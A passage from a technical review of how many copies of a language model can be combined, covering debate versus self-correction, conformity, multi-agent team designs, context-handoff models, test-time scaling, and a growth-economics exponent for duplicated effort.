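| | MMLU-Hard | GSM-Hard | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
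| Accuracy, one copy without revision | 55.5% | 10.0% | 30.3% |
| Accuracy, 30 copies, self-correction | 58.7% | 28.2% | 31.3% |
| Accuracy, 30 copies, debate | 57.9% | 26.4% | 31.8% |
| Effective answers, self-correction | 1.21 | 6.10 | 1.29 |
| Effective answers, noise | 1.37 | 6.44 | 1.76 |
| Effective answers, debate | 1.12 | 1.79 | 1.15 |

Debate was not significantly more accurate than self-correction on any task, and a statistical test put the difference within five points in either direction. On GSM-Hard, the accuracy of a vote among the copies' first answers stayed flat from 2 to 30 copies, while revision added 16 to 18 points, so nearly all the gain came from looking at the problem again. There was little gain on the two multiple-choice tasks.

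The size of the gain on GSM-Hard may be partly due to the prompt, which told the copies to write the answer before the reasoning. Each copy therefore gave its first answer without working through the problem, and could use its written reasoning only when it revised. A model that reasons before it answers would probably gain less from revising its answer.

The published figures imply that thirty debating copies also read 9 to 13 times as many tokens per question as thirty self-correcting ones.

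### How variety grows with the number of copies

Bertalanič and Fortuna summarize their results with the formula for the effective number of copies, $N/(1+(N-1)\rho)$. Here ρ measures how alike the copies' answers are rather than how often they are right or wrong together. They let ρ change with the size of the team:

$$\rho_N = cN^{-\beta}, \qquad N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{N}{1+c(N-1)N^{-\beta}}$$

The constant c is roughly how similar the answers are in a very small team, and β is how quickly that similarity falls as the team grows. The formula has three regimes.

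| β | Effective number for large N | Where it occurred |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | levels off at 1/c (hard ceiling) | debate on all three tasks, and every condition on multiple choice |
| between 0 and 1 | grows as $N^{\beta}/c$ (sublinear) | GSM-Hard without debate |
| 1 or more | grows in proportion to N (linear) | nowhere |

Under debate, c was 0.85 on MMLU-Hard, 0.57 on GSM-Hard and 0.81 on GPQA, which caps the number of effective answers at about 1.2, 1.8 and 1.2 respectively. For self-correction on GSM-Hard, c was 0.34 and β was 0.25, which gives 5.8 effective answers for 30 copies and about 12 for 300. The figure for 300 is an extrapolation, because the experiments stopped at 30 copies.

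The formula fits nearly perfectly in 44 combinations of model, task and condition, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the researchers fitted $N_{\text{eff}}/N$. When the effective number stays close to 1, that ratio is close to 1/N whatever the formula. A better test is to use results from teams of 2, 3 and 5 copies to predict those of teams of 7 to 30. For the three small open models, the average error was 5% to 12%, compared with 7% to 14% for a simpler formula with constant ρ. The exponent β therefore adds only a little accuracy on average, and it matters mainly on GSM-Hard without debate.

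Most of the variety among the six effective answers on GSM-Hard was in the wrong answers, because a wrong number can take many values, so they shouldn't be counted as six useful opinions. When the researchers measured similarity by whether the answers were right or wrong, the number of effective copies was capped in every condition and reached at most about 1.4 on GSM-Hard.

A low effective number isn't always a problem, since copies also agree when they all find the right answer. Qwen3-8B in reasoning mode answered 87.2% of the MMLU-Hard questions correctly by itself, and its debates had an effective number of 1.02. The larger Qwen2.5-32B also had lower ceilings than the 7B version on all three tasks.

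Bertalanič and Fortuna also derive the ceiling from a model of how copies influence each other. Suppose each copy sees k others in each of τ rounds. A copy that disagrees with the most common answer adopts it with probability $\alpha_1$ for each copy it sees giving that answer. If most copies already agree, each round multiplies the remaining disagreement by about $(1-\alpha_1)^k$, so that

$$\rho \approx 1-(1-\rho_0)(1-\alpha_1)^{k\tau}$$

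where $\rho_0$ is the likeness before the debate. Only the product kτ matters, so seeing four copies for two rounds has the same effect as seeing two copies for four. With $\rho_0 = 0.5$, $\alpha_1 = 0.1$ and kτ = 8, ρ rises to 0.78 and the ceiling falls from 2 effective answers to 1.3. The size of the team doesn't appear in the formula, which is why adding copies doesn't raise the ceiling.

In tests with different values of k and τ, combinations with the same product kτ usually ended with similar levels of agreement. But additional copies were less persuasive than the first few. On MMLU-Hard, in teams of 5, 38% of the copies that did not start with the most common answer had switched to it by the end, compared with 62% in teams of 30. If the additional copies had been equally persuasive, the figure for teams of 30 would have been about 97%.

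### Conformity

When copies debate, some switch to the majority's answer, whether it is right or wrong. In teams of 10 copies of Qwen2.5-7B, these switches corrected a wrong answer more often than they replaced a right one.

| | MMLU-Hard | GSM-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong copy facing a right majority adopts its answer | 89% | 79% |
| A right copy facing a wrong majority adopts its answer | 60% | 24% |
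| Share of all copies that went from wrong to right | 4.5% | 8.8% |
| Share of all copies that went from right to wrong | 2.5% | 0.5% |

The average copy was therefore more often right after the debate, yet the team did no better than a team of self-correcting copies. To see why, suppose ten copies answer two questions, and seven are right on the first but only three on the second. At the MMLU-Hard rates, about 2.7 of the three wrong copies on the first question switch to the right answer, and about 1.8 of the three right copies on the second switch to a wrong one. The share of right answers rises from 50% to about 54%, but the vote is still right on the first question and wrong on the second.

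The same is true in general for copies that only follow the majority. If p is the share of copies that are right, debate changes it to $p+(1-p)\alpha_l$ when p is above one half and to $p(1-\alpha_s)$ when it is below, where $\alpha_l$ and $\alpha_s$ are the two switching rates. Neither change can move p across one half, so the vote's result stays the same. Debate improves the vote only if some copies abandon a wrong majority, either because a minority's argument persuades them or because they find the mistake themselves. Self-correcting copies can find the mistake without any debate.

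Debate can also make answers worse. Wang and colleagues found that the most common error specific to discussion occurred when a copy with the right answer switched to a wrong one and the mistake spread, sometimes even when most copies had started out right.

Conformity also makes agreement less informative. After debating, all thirty copies gave the same answer on 47% of GSM-Hard problems, and that answer was wrong in more than half of those cases (26% of all problems). With self-correction, the copies were unanimous on 12% of the problems and wrong in about a quarter of those cases (3% of all problems). On GPQA, unanimous debaters were wrong about 63% of the time.

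Changing the rules of the debate can help. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, attribute the failures to what the rules reward. Copies that compete to win an argument write misleading messages, and copies told to reach a consensus drop useful disagreements too early. Copies asked to cooperate by sharing truthful, informative messages did better than those in earlier kinds of debate on tasks such as finding errors.

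How a debate ends also affects the results. In *Voting or Consensus?* (2025), having the copies refine their answers until they agreed worked 2.8% better on knowledge questions, while a final vote worked 13.2% better on reasoning problems. The comparison covered only the final decision, so the copies that voted had also discussed the problems first.

### Where debate beat a vote

The best result for debate is still the original one on arithmetic. The copies were identical, so a mixture of models can't explain the gain. Debate raised the score by nearly fifteen points, more than the combined gains from having one copy review its own answer (five points) and from voting (two points). Reading another solution may help a copy find an arithmetic slip that it misses in its own work. The experiment did not include a vote among three copies that had each reviewed their own answers, the control that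 removed debate's advantage on GSM-Hard.

Debate also beat voting with copies of GPT-3.5 on two chess tasks. Du and colleagues had the copies suggest moves, and Smit and colleagues had them track the state of a game. In both tasks, another copy's answer can reveal a mistake that is fairly easy to confirm, such as an illegal move. The gain on MedQA came only after the researchers tuned how often the copies agreed.

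All of these results come from models much weaker than those of 2026. Bertalanič and Fortuna ran debates with one recent commercial model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite with minimal reasoning, and found ceilings close to one effective answer. Their formula predicts that copies of the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro would nearly always agree, so they did not run debates with it, and the prediction remains untested.

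Debates between different models have produced some promising results. Du and colleagues had ChatGPT and Google's Bard debate 20 problems from GSM8K. Bard alone solved 11, ChatGPT alone solved 14, and the pair solved 17. Wang and colleagues tested groups made up of Bard, GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro. Without a worked example, the groups averaged 76% to 77%, while Gemini Pro, the best of the three, scored 74.4% alone. With a worked example, the groups and Gemini Pro alone both scored between 78% and 79%. The weaker models improved from round to round as they read Gemini Pro's answers.

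Bertalanič and Fortuna also tested teams of 30 that mixed three small models. These teams gave more varied answers than teams of identical copies on all three tasks. They were more accurate than the Qwen2.5-7B teams on GSM-Hard (32.0% against 26.4%), less accurate on MMLU-Hard (44.5% against 57.9%) and about as accurate on GPQA. The comparison is rough because the mixed teams answered only 200 questions per task.

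None of these mixed-team experiments included a plain vote among the same models. Mixing models can improve a vote without any discussion, so the gains don't show that the debate itself helped.

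## Dividing one task among copies

Copies that vote or debate all see the whole problem, while copies in a team each take a different part. Each copy's context, the text it can read as it writes, holds only what its part needs and any messages from the others. When only one copy does a part, there are no other votes to correct its mistakes. Copies learn what the others have found only through messages, which are usually much shorter than the work behind them.

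Tran and Kiela showed that a single agent does at least as well as a team that passes summaries, if both get the same number of reasoning tokens (described in Anchan and Sen, 2026, *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*). Their proof uses the data processing inequality, which implies that a summary can't contain more information about the answer than the text it came from. The proof also assumes that the single agent makes perfect use of its context, however long it gets. Real models don't, so a team could still do better if a single agent loses more from a long context than the team loses in its messages.

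### Four arrangements under one budget

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared a single agent with four kinds of team:

- In an independent team, the agents have no contact with each other, and an aggregator joins their outputs at the end.
- In a centralized team, one agent acts as orchestrator. It splits the task, hands out the parts, checks the results and may order further rounds.
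- In a decentralized team, every agent can message every other, as in a debate.
- A hybrid team has an orchestrator and also allows some direct messages between the other agents.

The independent team's aggregator does not compare the agents' outputs or take a majority vote, so any agent's mistakes can end up in the answer.

The researchers ran nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on four benchmarks, and eight of them on two more. They tested each pairing of model and benchmark in five arrangements, for 260 configurations in total. Every system had the same prompts, tools and total number of reasoning steps, so each member of a team had fewer steps than an agent working alone. However, the systems were less closely matched in computation. A centralized team succeeded about as often as one agent (46.3% against 46.6%), but the single agent had 3.1 times as many successes per token.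 The team must therefore have used about three times as many tokens, presumably because the budget did not cover all the messages.

The table gives the single agent's average success rate on each benchmark and the relative change with two of the teams.

| Benchmark | Task | One agent | Independent team | Centralized team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | analyzing companies | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% |
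| BrowseComp-Plus | finding facts across websites | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% |
| Terminal-Bench | working on a command line | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified | fixing software issues | 52.2% | −14.9% | −3.1% |
| PlanCraft | crafting objects in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.3% |
| Workbench | office tasks | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% |

In absolute terms, the largest gain was from 34.9% to 63.1% and the largest loss was from 56.8% to 17.0%. The average change across all teams and benchmarks was −0.3%. Decentralized teams had the best average success rate, 47.7%, but they needed 26 turns per task, compared with 7 for a single agent. A turn is one step of reasoning and the response to it.

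The records of individual runs explain the extremes. To craft a diorite wall in PlanCraft, a single agent looks up the recipe, moves the material into place and crafts the wall. A centralized team gave the recipe to one agent, the inventory to a second and the crafting to a third. The lookup is instant and every agent can see the inventory, so only the third agent had useful work, and the team used much of its budget on messages. A financial question is much easier to divide. One agent can study regulation and news, another the company's filings and a third its operations, without waiting for each other.

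The small differences in the table mean little. On SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, each configuration attempted only 20 tasks, and the uncertainty in a single success rate was about 20 percentage points either way.

### The 45% threshold and the 17-fold errors

Kim and colleagues fitted a regression to all 260 results to predict when a team of agents helps. Its best-known finding is that adding agents tends to make the result worse once a single agent solves more than about 45% of a set of tasks.

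In the fitted formula, the effect of a larger team is proportional to

$$0.040-0.236\,z$$

where z is the single agent's success rate, measured in standard deviations from the mean. The effect is zero at z = 0.17, which corresponds to a success rate of about 45%. But the 0.040 is not significantly different from zero, and its 95% interval runs from −0.074 to 0.155. Even if the other coefficient were exact, the threshold could lie anywhere between z = −0.31 and z = 0.66.

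The data come from only six benchmarks, and results on the same benchmark tend to be similar. When Kim and colleagues allowed for this, the term that produces the threshold was no longer significant. They say that their finding survives, but the coefficient that stayed significant shows only that systems score higher where a single agent scores higher. The threshold has some better support from SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, where it matched the outcome for 15 of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark.

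The 45% figure is therefore a statistical pattern in these data, with exceptions in both directions. Decentralized teams gained 5.6% on Workbench, where one agent solved 62.9% of tasks, while centralized teams lost 19.2% on Terminal-Bench, where one agent solved 34.4%. Chance would also produce part of the pattern. If a single agent happens to do well on 20 tasks, its measured success rate is too high, and a team will look worse by comparison.

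The full regression explains about 37% of the variation in results it was not fitted to (a cross-validated R² of 0.373). A version with only the model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents explains 36%, so the detailed measures of coordination add about one percentage point. The full regression does better at choosing among arrangements, and correctly predicted the best one for 87% of the configurations left out of the fit. But those configurations came from the same six benchmarks, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that predicting success rates on an unfamiliar benchmark is much harder.

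Kim and colleagues report that errors grow by a factor of 17.2 in independent teams, 7.8 in decentralized teams, 5.1 in hybrid teams and 4.4 in centralized teams, where the orchestrator can catch mistakes before they reach the answer. These factors are estimates of how much extra work failed coordination causes, based on the tokens in each run's records. They do not compare the numbers of wrong answers. A single agent failed on 53.4% of the tasks and independent teams on 63.0%, which is 1.18 times as many. Once the regression included the other measures, the error factor had no significant effect of its own.

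Having an orchestrator check the work reduced some kinds of mistakes. Agents working alone left out something they had already established in 15.8% to 25.2% of cases, compared with 8.3% for centralized teams. But agents in a team can also misread a message, disagree about the division of work or lose track of the shared state, which a single agent can't do. These errors occurred in 12.4% of cases for hybrid teams and 1.8% for centralized teams.

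### How large a team should be

If every agent can talk to every other, a team of n has n(n − 1)/2 possible lines of communication, which is 6 for four agents, 28 for eight and 496 for thirty-two. Fred Brooks made much the same point about programmers in *The Mythical Man-Month*, arguing that adding people to a late project makes it later.

In Kim and colleagues' data, the number of turns grew roughly as the number of agents to the power 1.7, so doubling a team more than tripled its turns. They conclude that a fixed budget leaves each agent too little room to reason once a team has more than three or four. In their own test with up to nine agents, however, teams of Gemini 2.0 Flash improved up to seven agents and then got worse, while decentralized teams of the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro peaked earlier.

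Kim and colleagues cite two studies of how teams scale. Qian and colleagues studied teams of more than a thousand agents and proposed that quality follows a logistic curve as the team grows, rising slowly at first, then steeply, and then leveling off. This implies that most of the agents in a very large team add almost nothing. Wang et al. found no universal pattern in how teams scale, and a logistic curve that fits one kind of task and one arrangement may not fit another.

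Wu, Liang and Hu (2026), in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, report an optimum of about eight agents. They had teams of 1 to 32 copies of Moonshot's Kimi K2 model build eight web applications, such as an online shop and a library system. Token use per agent fell as teams grew, was lowest at six to eight agents, and then rose.

That is an optimum only in a narrow sense. Suppose a project needs F tokens however large the team is, a tokens for each agent, and b tokens for each pair of agents, counting n² pairs for simplicity. Then the tokens per agent are

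$$\frac{F+an+bn^2}{n}=\frac{F}{n}+a+bn$$

which is lowest at n = √(F/b). With F = 64b, the lowest point is at eight agents. But someone who wants one application pays for all the tokens, and that total rises with every agent. It rose in Wu and colleagues' experiment too, which did not measure the quality of the applications at each team size. The result shows where coordination starts to cost more than it spreads, and gives no reason to prefer eight agents to one.

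One proposed remedy is a centralized team with specialized roles, in which most messages go through a coordinator. It was comparable to existing systems in quality and token use, but it took longer.

### What developers report about their own systems

The commercial systems of 2026 are mostly centralized. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol has a setting called ultra, in which a primary agent delegates work to subagents, which run in parallel, and then combines their results. Ultra uses four agents by default. The scores in the table come from OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026). BrowseComp tests whether a model can find obscure facts by searching, and SEC-Bench Pro tests whether it can demonstrate flaws in complex software.

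| Benchmark | One agent | Four agents | Failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 90.4% | 92.2% | 19% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 88.8% | 91.9% | 28% |
| SEC-Bench Pro | 71.2% | 74.3% | 11% |

OpenAI also ran 16 agents on BrowseComp and SEC-Bench Pro. It reports that adding agents gave better results in less time on all three benchmarks. The times are estimates from offline simulations, and for teams they include only the primary agent's time.

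These are OpenAI's figures for its own product, and the systems compared did not use equal amounts of computation. OpenAI describes ultra as trading more tokens for better and faster results. A single agent given as many tokens as the whole team might have done as well, though more slowly, and so might four separate attempts followed by a vote. The announcement includes neither comparison.

Still, the gains appeared where one agent already scored between 71% and 90%, far above Kim and colleagues' threshold. On Terminal-Bench, their centralized teams of older models lost 19%, while OpenAI's team gained three points on a newer version of the benchmark. Possible reasons include the larger budget and differences in training. OpenAI trained its model to coordinate several agents, according to *The builder’s guide to GPT‑5.6* (2026), whereas Kim and colleagues used general models and did not tune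 the prompts for each model.

Anthropic's 2025 account of its multi-agent research system is often cited for how much computation teams use. Kim and colleagues repeat its finding that agents consume 15 times more tokens, but they don't give the baseline. This is another figure reported by a developer, and it can't show how much a team adds when computation is held equal.

### When splitting beats one long run

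Anchan and Sen model the choice between one agent and a chain of agents that take turns. A task has L steps, all of which must succeed. The more text an agent has accumulated, the more likely it is to fail at the next step, and they call this extra risk the attention tax. A fresh agent avoids it but has to start from its predecessor's summary. Whatever the summary leaves out also raises the risk of failure, and they call this increase the handoff tax.

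If a step fails with probability ε, its loss is g = −log(1 − ε). Losses add up where probabilities of success would multiply, and the whole task succeeds with probability $e^{-G}$, where G is the total loss. Suppose the loss grows in a straight line with the number of tokens c in the context, so that $g(c)=g_0+\lambda c$. Each step adds k tokens, a summary is s tokens long, and each handoff costs h. If a new agent takes over after every step, the chain's total loss is lower than the single agent's by

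$$(L-1)\left(\tfrac12\lambda kL-\lambda s-h\right)$$

The attention tax grows with the square of L, because every step adds to the burden on all later ones, while the handoffs cost the same amount each time. The chain therefore wins once

$$L>\frac{2(h+\lambda s)}{\lambda k}$$

If context length makes no difference (λ = 0), the chain never wins, which is Tran and Kiela's conclusion.

Anchan and Sen give the example of an agent that reconciles a ledger, one transaction per step. The instructions are 1,000 tokens long, each transaction adds 400, a summary has 300, and the loss per handoff, h, is 0.02. With c tokens in context, the loss per step is $0.002+0.000005c$, so a single agent's chance of failing a step rises from about 1% at the start to 19% by the hundredth transaction. The threshold is 2(0.02 + 0.0015)/0.002 = 21.5, so for ledgers of 22 or more transactions, changing agents after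 each transaction is better than using a single agent throughout.

Changing that often is wasteful, though. The best number of steps per agent is about

$$m^*=\sqrt{\frac{2h}{\lambda k}}$$

which is 4.5 here. The chance of getting the whole ledger right is then:

| Transactions | One agent | New agent every step | New agent every five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 84% | 75% | 85% |
| 20 | 57% | 56% | 71% |
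| 50 | 5.5% | 22% | 41% |
| 100 | 0.002% | 4.8% | 16% |

With five steps per agent, the chain is already slightly ahead at ten transactions. None of the systems does well at a hundred transactions, because even a fresh agent has a small chance of making a mistake on each one, and those chances add up.

Anchan and Sen then ran a real version with gpt-oss-20b at low reasoning effort. They compared a single agent with a chain in which each agent handled five transactions, using 100 ledgers of each length. Some transactions canceled an earlier one identified only by a number, so the agent had to find the amount in its context or in the summary. The single agent's failure rate per step rose from 2.7% with under 2,000 tokens of context to 71% with over 36,000.

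| Transactions | One agent: final balance right | Chain of agents: final balance right |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 49% | 64% |
| 50 | 4% | 18% |
| 100 | 0% | 10% |

They also predicted how often the chain would get every step right, apart from percentage fees, and pass the balance on correctly. They based the predictions only on measurements of the single agent and of separate handoffs. The predicted rates for the three lengths were 61%, 27% and 7%, and the actual rates were 69%, 24% and 11%.

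The test is less strict than it looks because the researchers settled the details of the analysis after all the runs had finished. Their estimate of the handoff tax was also so uncertain that the true value could be zero. The crossover in the model was at ten transactions, but they tested no ledger shorter than 20, so they confirmed that the chain wins on long ledgers without observing the point where it starts to. The chain generated about twice as many tokens as the single agent on the shortest ledgers, mostly in summaries, although the two were equal on the longest. The task also doesn't require an AI model, since a spreadsheet would reconcile these ledgers perfectly.

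Long contexts don't hurt every skill equally. In another experiment, Anchan and Sen placed up to 63,000 tokens of irrelevant text before arithmetic problems. The same model got about 5% of the answers wrong at every length. An instruction at the top of the text told it to put the answer on a separate line. It always did so with short contexts, but it failed more often as the text grew, reaching a quarter of its replies at the longest length.

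Teams have also beaten one agent on a harder task at a similar cost. Anchan and Sen cite Jwalapuram et al., who tested GPT-5 on investors' transactions hidden in long tables of prices. A vote among its answers scored 57.0 and cost $478. An expert-designed team with separate agents for each investor scored 96.5 and cost $555. Six systems that design their own teams gained at most 6.6 points on this task, at two to five times the cost. The same expert design raised GPT-4o only from 22.1 to 22.6, since giving agents fresh contexts can't help a model that fails even on short contexts.

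In the model, a chain of copies is the same system as one agent that summarizes its own work and clears its context, so the benefit comes from the fresh context and doesn't require a second copy. OpenAI reports something similar for GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles. When the agent kept its earlier reasoning and compressed long histories, its score rose from 13.3% to 38.3% with about a sixth of the output tokens. Extra copies add the ability to work on separate parts at the same time.

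### Several votes or one longer run

Anchan and Sen use the same approach to compare N votes with one run that thinks N times as long. Both eventually stop improving. If all wrong answers count as the same one, a very large vote fails on the problems that a single copy gets wrong more than half the time. They call the share of these problems F. A single run that can think without limit still fails on some share of problems, ε∞. With enough computation, voting is better than longer thinking if F is below ε∞ and worse if F is above it.

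In their example, one run with a budget of b units fails with probability $0.08+0.22e^{-b}$, which is 16.1% with one unit and 8% with unlimited thinking. With probability ρ all copies succeed or fail together, and otherwise their outcomes are independent. Then ρ is the error correlation, and F = 0.161ρ.

| Total budget | One longer run fails | Vote fails, ρ = 0.2 | Vote fails, ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
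| 1 unit | 16.1% | 16.1% | 16.1% |
| 3 units | 9.1% | 8.8% | 14.3% |
| Unlimited | 8.0% | 3.2% | 12.9% |

The two limits are equal at ρ = 0.08/0.161, or about 0.5. In general, the correlation alone doesn't determine F, but it does set an upper bound. If a single run fails with probability ε below one half, then

$$F\le\frac{\rho\,\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)}{\rho\,\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)+(\tfrac12-\varepsilon)^2}$$

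For an easy step with ε = 5.5% and ρ = 0.12, a large vote's failure rate F is at most 3.1%, so the vote beats longer thinking if unlimited thinking would still fail more than 3.1% of the time. The bound is almost useless on hard problems. GPT-5.3-Codex failed on about 43% of Verus-SpecGym with ρ = 0.45, so F could be as high as 96%.

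## How far a population of copies exceeds one instance

An operator can use a hundred copies to finish the same work sooner or to solve problems that one copy would miss. The two uses compete because a copy that is retrying one problem can't work on another at the same time.

### What a hundred copies buy

Suppose one run takes an hour and the operator has the 100 problems from the earlier example, where p is 0.9 for 50 problems, 0.1 for 30 and 0 for 20.

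| Use of the copies | Problems solved | Hours | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One copy, one attempt per problem | 48 | 100 | 100 |
| 100 copies, each on its own problem | 48 | 1 | 100 |
| 100 copies, 10 attempts per problem, perfect checker | 69.5 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 100 copies, 100 attempts per problem, perfect checker | 80 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 100 copies, vote on each problem, wrong answers all different | 80 | 100 | 10,000 |
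| 100 copies, vote on each problem, wrong answers all the same | 50 | 100 | 10,000 |

When each copy works on a different problem, the copies finish about 100 times faster than one copy but solve no more problems. The actual speedup is somewhat smaller because a batch isn't finished until its longest run ends. When all the copies work on each problem together, they solve between 2 and 32 more problems but take as long as one copy did.

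If the copies stop working on a problem once the checker accepts an answer, solving 80 problems takes about 2,360 runs instead of 10,000. Raising the limit from 10 attempts per problem to 100 accounts for about 1,900 of those runs and solves 10.5 more problems, at about 180 runs each. On new problems from the same mix, the model solves one for every 2.1 runs. The extra attempts are therefore worthwhile only if solving one of these harder problems is worth nearly 90 times as much as solving a new one.

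Formal proofs, programs with thorough tests and puzzles with easily checked solutions resemble the checker rows. Competition mathematics with numerical answers falls between the two voting rows. On olympiad problems, Nitarach's eight voting copies averaged 39.3 out of 50. The organizers found a right answer to about 49 among 100 attempts by the same model, but they may have used a different set of problems. Multiple-choice science questions are closer to the last row, because many wrong answers match.

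Voting helps little on factual questions when the model doesn't know the fact. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) reports that only one of the models it tested, Gemini 2.5 Flash, improved consistently with more votes. That model gained 4% on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, with 15 times the computation. Voting made hallucinated answers rarer for every model, however.

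Queues of unrelated jobs, such as bug reports or documents to review, resemble the second row. Here the number of jobs done per hour grows almost in proportion to the number of copies, even if the model is mediocre.

Some tasks, such as making a program run faster, have a score instead of a right answer. If the operator can measure the score exactly, the best of 100 attempts beats one further attempt with probability 100/101, because each of the 101 is equally likely to be the best. How much better it is depends on how widely the attempts vary, so 100 nearly identical designs gain the operator very little. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the best of 10 is on average 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 is 2.5 above, and the best of 1,000 is 3.2 above.

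### One instance with the same computation

Independent attempts at a problem succeed equally often whether they run in parallel or one after another, so 100 copies that each try once differ from one instance that tries 100 times only in speed. The single instance can do better than the copies only if it uses what it wrote in earlier attempts.

Before reasoning models were common, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, trained a version of Google's PaLM 2 to revise its own answers. On 500 MATH problems, N revisions in a row narrowly beat N separate attempts, whether a vote or a judge chose the final answer. Simply using the last revision would have lost many good answers, because revision turned about 38% of correct answers into wrong ones.

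On easy problems, the model did best by spending its whole budget on one chain of revisions, while on harder ones it did best by splitting the budget among several chains. By choosing the mix to suit each problem's difficulty, Snell and colleagues outperformed ordinary best-of-n with as little as a quarter of the computation, for example with 64 samples instead of 256. This comparison leaves out the 2,048 samples per problem they used to estimate difficulty. No method helped much on the hardest problems.

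Later tests on reasoning models seem to conflict unless one separates coverage from accuracy. Separate copies do well on coverage, the measure that matters when a checker exists. *Revisiting the Test-Time Scaling of o1-like Models* (2025) tested QwQ and a 32-billion-weight model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. For the same number of generated tokens, separate solutions raised coverage significantly more than repeated self-revision did.

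Rance, Pizzati and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling*, found a likely reason why several copies can outperform one. They tested three methods of building on earlier answers, using three models on mathematics and game problems. In 53.8% of runs, the model settled within four steps into an "attractor", a set of similar answers that it rarely leaves. This share ranged from 23% to 89% across the 27 combinations of method, model and benchmark. In about 15% of cases where two runs on the same question both ended in attractors, one was entirely wrong and the other was not. Some runs had therefore settled on a wrong answer even though the model could reach a right one.

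With 60 answers per question for each method, gpt-oss-120b building on its own answers did not consistently cover more problems than separate attempts. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of copies, because the separate attempts came from a random mixture of the three models, none of which was a frontier system. When Rance and colleagues also switched models at random during the sequential runs, coverage was 3.3 points higher than with separate attempts. Switching helps because one model may not get stuck on the same answer as another, a difference that copies of the same model lack.

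Without a checker, one longer run has usually beaten a vote among shorter ones. In *Faster and Better LLMs via Latency-Aware Test-Time Scaling*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model on MATH-500 with budgets of 1,024 to 8,192 tokens. One long chain of thought used its tokens more efficiently than a vote among short ones, but voting could reach the same accuracy up to 1.6 times faster because the short chains ran in parallel.

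The gap is larger on long procedures. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) tested Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, on carrying out many steps in sequence. At each step, the experiment replaced the chain of thought with a vote among short answers that used as many tokens in total. The vote did only slightly better than a single short answer and far worse than the chain of thought, because none of the short answers has room to work out the step.

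*Reasoning Cache* (2026) describes a model with 4 billion weights that reasons, summarizes its progress and continues from the summary. On olympiad problems, one run of 256,000 tokens was significantly more accurate than a vote among 16 runs of 16,000 tokens each. The developers had trained the model to work this way, which may explain why it kept improving when the models in Rance and colleagues' study, which lacked this training, stopped improving.

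In *ParaThinker* (2025), a single chain of thought stopped improving at 32,000 tokens on the AIME 2024 competition, while two to eight parallel chains continued to improve. Using a model trained to combine the chains into one answer was more accurate than a majority vote, by 4.3% for a model with 1.5 billion weights and 2.0% for one with 7 billion. The pattern is consistent with Anchan and Sen's model, in which longer thinking is more accurate than voting until it approaches its limit, after which voting is more accurate if the copies share few errors.

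Agents have trouble both with using longer runs and with choosing among separate runs. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (Li, Ming and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 496 long tasks in searching, coding, reasoning and tool use. To lengthen a run, the test program told an agent that wanted to stop to keep working. Accuracy usually rose at first and then leveled off or fell, and for some agents it fell from the start. As the budget grew, individual tasks went from solved to unsolved and back, partly because agents lost right answers as the history got longer, and partly because each budget was tested with a fresh run, so results varied by chance. Separate runs increased pass@N, the share of tasks solved by at least one of N runs, but the agents often failed to identify the right result among them.

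A run can also be too short for a task, no matter how many copies there are. Across 289 tasks in software and computer security, the UK's AI Security Institute found that tasks that take people longer also take agents more tokens, as measured by the fewest tokens any agent needed to solve each task. If a task needs at least a million tokens, a hundred runs of 100,000 tokens each will all fail unless the copies pass their progress on to one another.

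### The exponent for duplicated effort

Benchmarks measure how many fixed problems a group solves. Growth economists ask how much faster knowledge grows when more people look for new ideas, and these people can choose different problems. In *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (1995), the economist Charles Jones writes the rate of discovery as

$$\dot A=\delta L^{\lambda}A^{\phi}$$

Here A is the stock of ideas, L is the number of researchers, and δ is a constant. The exponent φ describes how existing ideas make new ones easier or harder to find. The exponent λ, between 0 and 1, accounts for researchers duplicating one another's work. With everything else fixed, multiplying the researchers by N multiplies discoveries by $N^\lambda$.

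| λ | 100 copies | 10,000 copies |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 3.2 times | 10 times |
| 0.5 | 10 times | 100 times |
| 0.75 | 32 times | 1,000 times |
| 1 | 100 times | 10,000 times |

The exponent for any two group sizes is the logarithm of the ratio of their outputs divided by the logarithm of the ratio of the sizes. In the 100-problem example, it is 1 if each copy takes its own problem. If every copy attempts every problem, it is 0.11 with a checker and 0.01 with a vote when the wrong answers match. GPT-5's results on FrontierMath give an exponent of 0.13 from one run to 32, and 0.04 for the last doubling.

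These exponents are low because the copies all try the same list of problems. On a single problem that is extremely hard but checkable, the chance of success is still small but grows almost in proportion to the number of copies, so the exponent is near 1.

It is hard to measure λ for human research. Suppose that A grows at a constant rate g and the number of researchers at a constant rate n. Dividing Jones's equation by A shows that $L^\lambda A^{\phi-1}$ must then stay constant, which gives

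$$g=\frac{\lambda n}{1-\phi}$$

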